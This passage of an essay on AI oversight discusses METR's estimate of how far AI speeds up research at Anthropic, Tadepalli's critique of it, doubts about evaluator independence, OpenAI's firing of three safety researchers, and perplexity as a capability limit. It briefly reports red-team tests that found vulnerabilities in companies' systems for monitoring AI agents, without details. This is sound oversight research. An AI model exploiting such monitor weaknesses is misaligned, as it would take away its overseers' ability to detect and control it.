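The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later had doubts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and that forecasting AI that outperforms top experts at everything requires a further step from one to the other. People with long timelines mostly dispute that step. They think an AI that is brilliant at AI research might still lack data about medicine, law or running a factory,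 and would have to collect it no faster than the outside world allows.

This objection is correct but limited. METR measured what was happening inside one AI company, so someone who expected a bottleneck outside AI research has learned little about it from those measurements. But the objection doesn't weaken the forecast that SAR will arrive in 2027. It weakens only the inference from SAR to later progress, which the AI Futures Project treats as more AI research done by faster researchers. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck outside AI research plausible but doesn't claim to have shown that one exists.

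Tadepalli's other arguments do bear on SAR. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test should give them more computing power. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling the usual growth of experimental compute raises the overall pace by a factor of 1.24. If Anthropic's pace had exactly doubled, that would leave a factor of 2/1.24, or about 1.6, for AI and everything else. AI would still matter a lot, but 80 percent would be too high.

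Tadepalli also thinks the staff's 12-fold speed-up is far too large, and that even 7-fold has absurd consequences. In the model, making every researcher 7 times faster is worth about as much as having 49 times as many researchers, because people can't divide up a problem perfectly. Anthropic should then be willing to fire 98 percent of its researchers to keep its best AI, and Tadepalli suspects few people there would agree to that. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues, or 30 percent of their computing power, to have the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3.

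The OpenAI answers are a useful check because respondents had to think about what they would give up, whereas it is easy to say "12 times" in a poll. The comparison is imperfect because the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing and come from a different company. Tadepalli's remaining evidence is Google DeepMind, whose published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. Yet it caught up with both on public benchmarks during the fall. If AI assistance mattered as much as METR believes, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind, unless its competitors are holding back much better models than the ones they sell.

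METR may have good replies to some of this criticism, but it would need Anthropic's permission to give them. For example, if METR saw how much computing power went to experiments, it might be able to answer Tadepalli with a single number. Critics of MIRI's secrecy had the same problem in 2019, though this time the critic at least knows roughly which fact is missing.

### How much one evaluator can settle

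In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. SE Gyges, who had earlier attacked *AI 2027*, rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR isn't independent or large enough and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

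METR's relationships with AI companies are more of a worry than its funding. It relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so it could survive without Anthropic's free tokens. But it can't replace the access that companies give it. If a company stops inviting an evaluator, the evaluator has nothing to evaluate, and its staff know this when they decide how harshly to phrase a finding.

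This doesn't seem to have made METR timid. It rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May, was invited back, and then revealed the difference between the public and private wording in November. In March, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In an October review of another part of the August risk report, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

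Gyges is right about authority, as the November report shows. A bank supervisor gets its powers from the state, and the bank can't decide which of the supervisor's reasons the public may read, but Anthropic could decide which of METR's reasons the public read. METR's only real protections were its right to say that something was missing and its control over its own conclusions. Those terms are worth having, since a silent redaction would be much worse, but they leave the company in control of the evidence. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

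The lack of settled methods for measuring the risk that people will lose control of AI is a deeper difficulty, which Cotra had described in September, before any of this came out. Auditors of company accounts apply settled rules, so two good auditors should reach similar answers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are planning to "verify" and "audit" safety claims that companies haven't yet made in a form anyone could check. She thinks researchers can't develop settled methods while they have to rely on opaque judgment. An evaluator who sees everything and publishes only a verdict may well be right, but other researchers can't learn from the verdict how to evaluate the risk themselves.

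A second evaluator would help more than a larger METR. METR's own team wasn't unanimous about the factor of 2, so another competent group with the same data might have settled on 1.4 or 2.5, and readers would have learned how much the answer depends on who is judging. Giving three more people access would add little risk of a leak at a company where many employees already know the secrets. But the second group would need to come from outside METR's circle. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with her post on METR's findings, and all of them belong to the same small community of forecasters and safety researchers. Agreement among them about what the redacted report means would be much less reassuring than agreement among strangers.

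### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who will talk to it. On October 9, 2026, while METR was still working at Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported OpenAI's account and theirs. OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

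The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged people inside the company from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't decide who is right without knowing what the researchers told METR and what they were allowed to tell it, and OpenAI has an obvious reason not to publish that. Both accounts could be partly true, since employees can break a reasonable rule about sensitive information while doing something the company hired them to do. The dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 also concerned what he had shared with outsiders.

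Whoever is right, other employees will have noticed. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on about 15 interviews, and such interviews are most useful when someone volunteers a doubt that isn't in the company's data. Employees who aren't sure what they are allowed to say can stay safe by saying less. Kokotajlo's proposal that employees should be free to criticize safety arguments in public would reduce that uncertainty, if companies wrote down in advance which technical details remained off limits. METR did continue to publish its work with OpenAI. On October 22 it released the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its agents, carried out with the nonprofit Redwood Research, which had found a number of new vulnerabilities.

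### Publishing perplexity

AI companies sometimes publish internal figures without an evaluator. On November 30, The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise a limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Such an agreement needs a common measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate.

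A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity equals *e* raised to the power of the loss used in the scaling laws. To take invented figures, a fall in loss from 2.00 to 1.78 is a fall in perplexity from 7.4 to 5.9, and under the original scaling law it would suggest about ten times the computing power.

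A competitor could use numbers like these to estimate how far ahead Anthropic is, but not to learn how it got there. Such numbers reveal much less than an analysis of research bottlenecks would. Kokotajlo's leaderboard would have had the same advantage. In the race models of the 2010s and 2020s, knowing rivals' positions can make developers more or less careful, depending on how close they turn out to be.

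Kaplan nevertheless argued against using perplexity as the limit. Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and it is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at a task without making it better at predicting text. A company could stay under the limit while its models became far more capable. These are good objections, and Kaplan made them while publishing the figures, so readers could weigh both together.

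Anthropic published its perplexity figures on the same day that it refused to give Byrne's committee the unredacted METR report. The figures can help readers judge how capable the company's models are, but not whether AI is the reason the models are improving faster. To judge that, readers would want to know how much of Anthropic's computing power went to experiments in each of the last two years. Publishing those two numbers would disclose something about the company's priorities but not what the experiments found, and it would help a great deal in determining whether Tadepalli or METR is closer to the truth.
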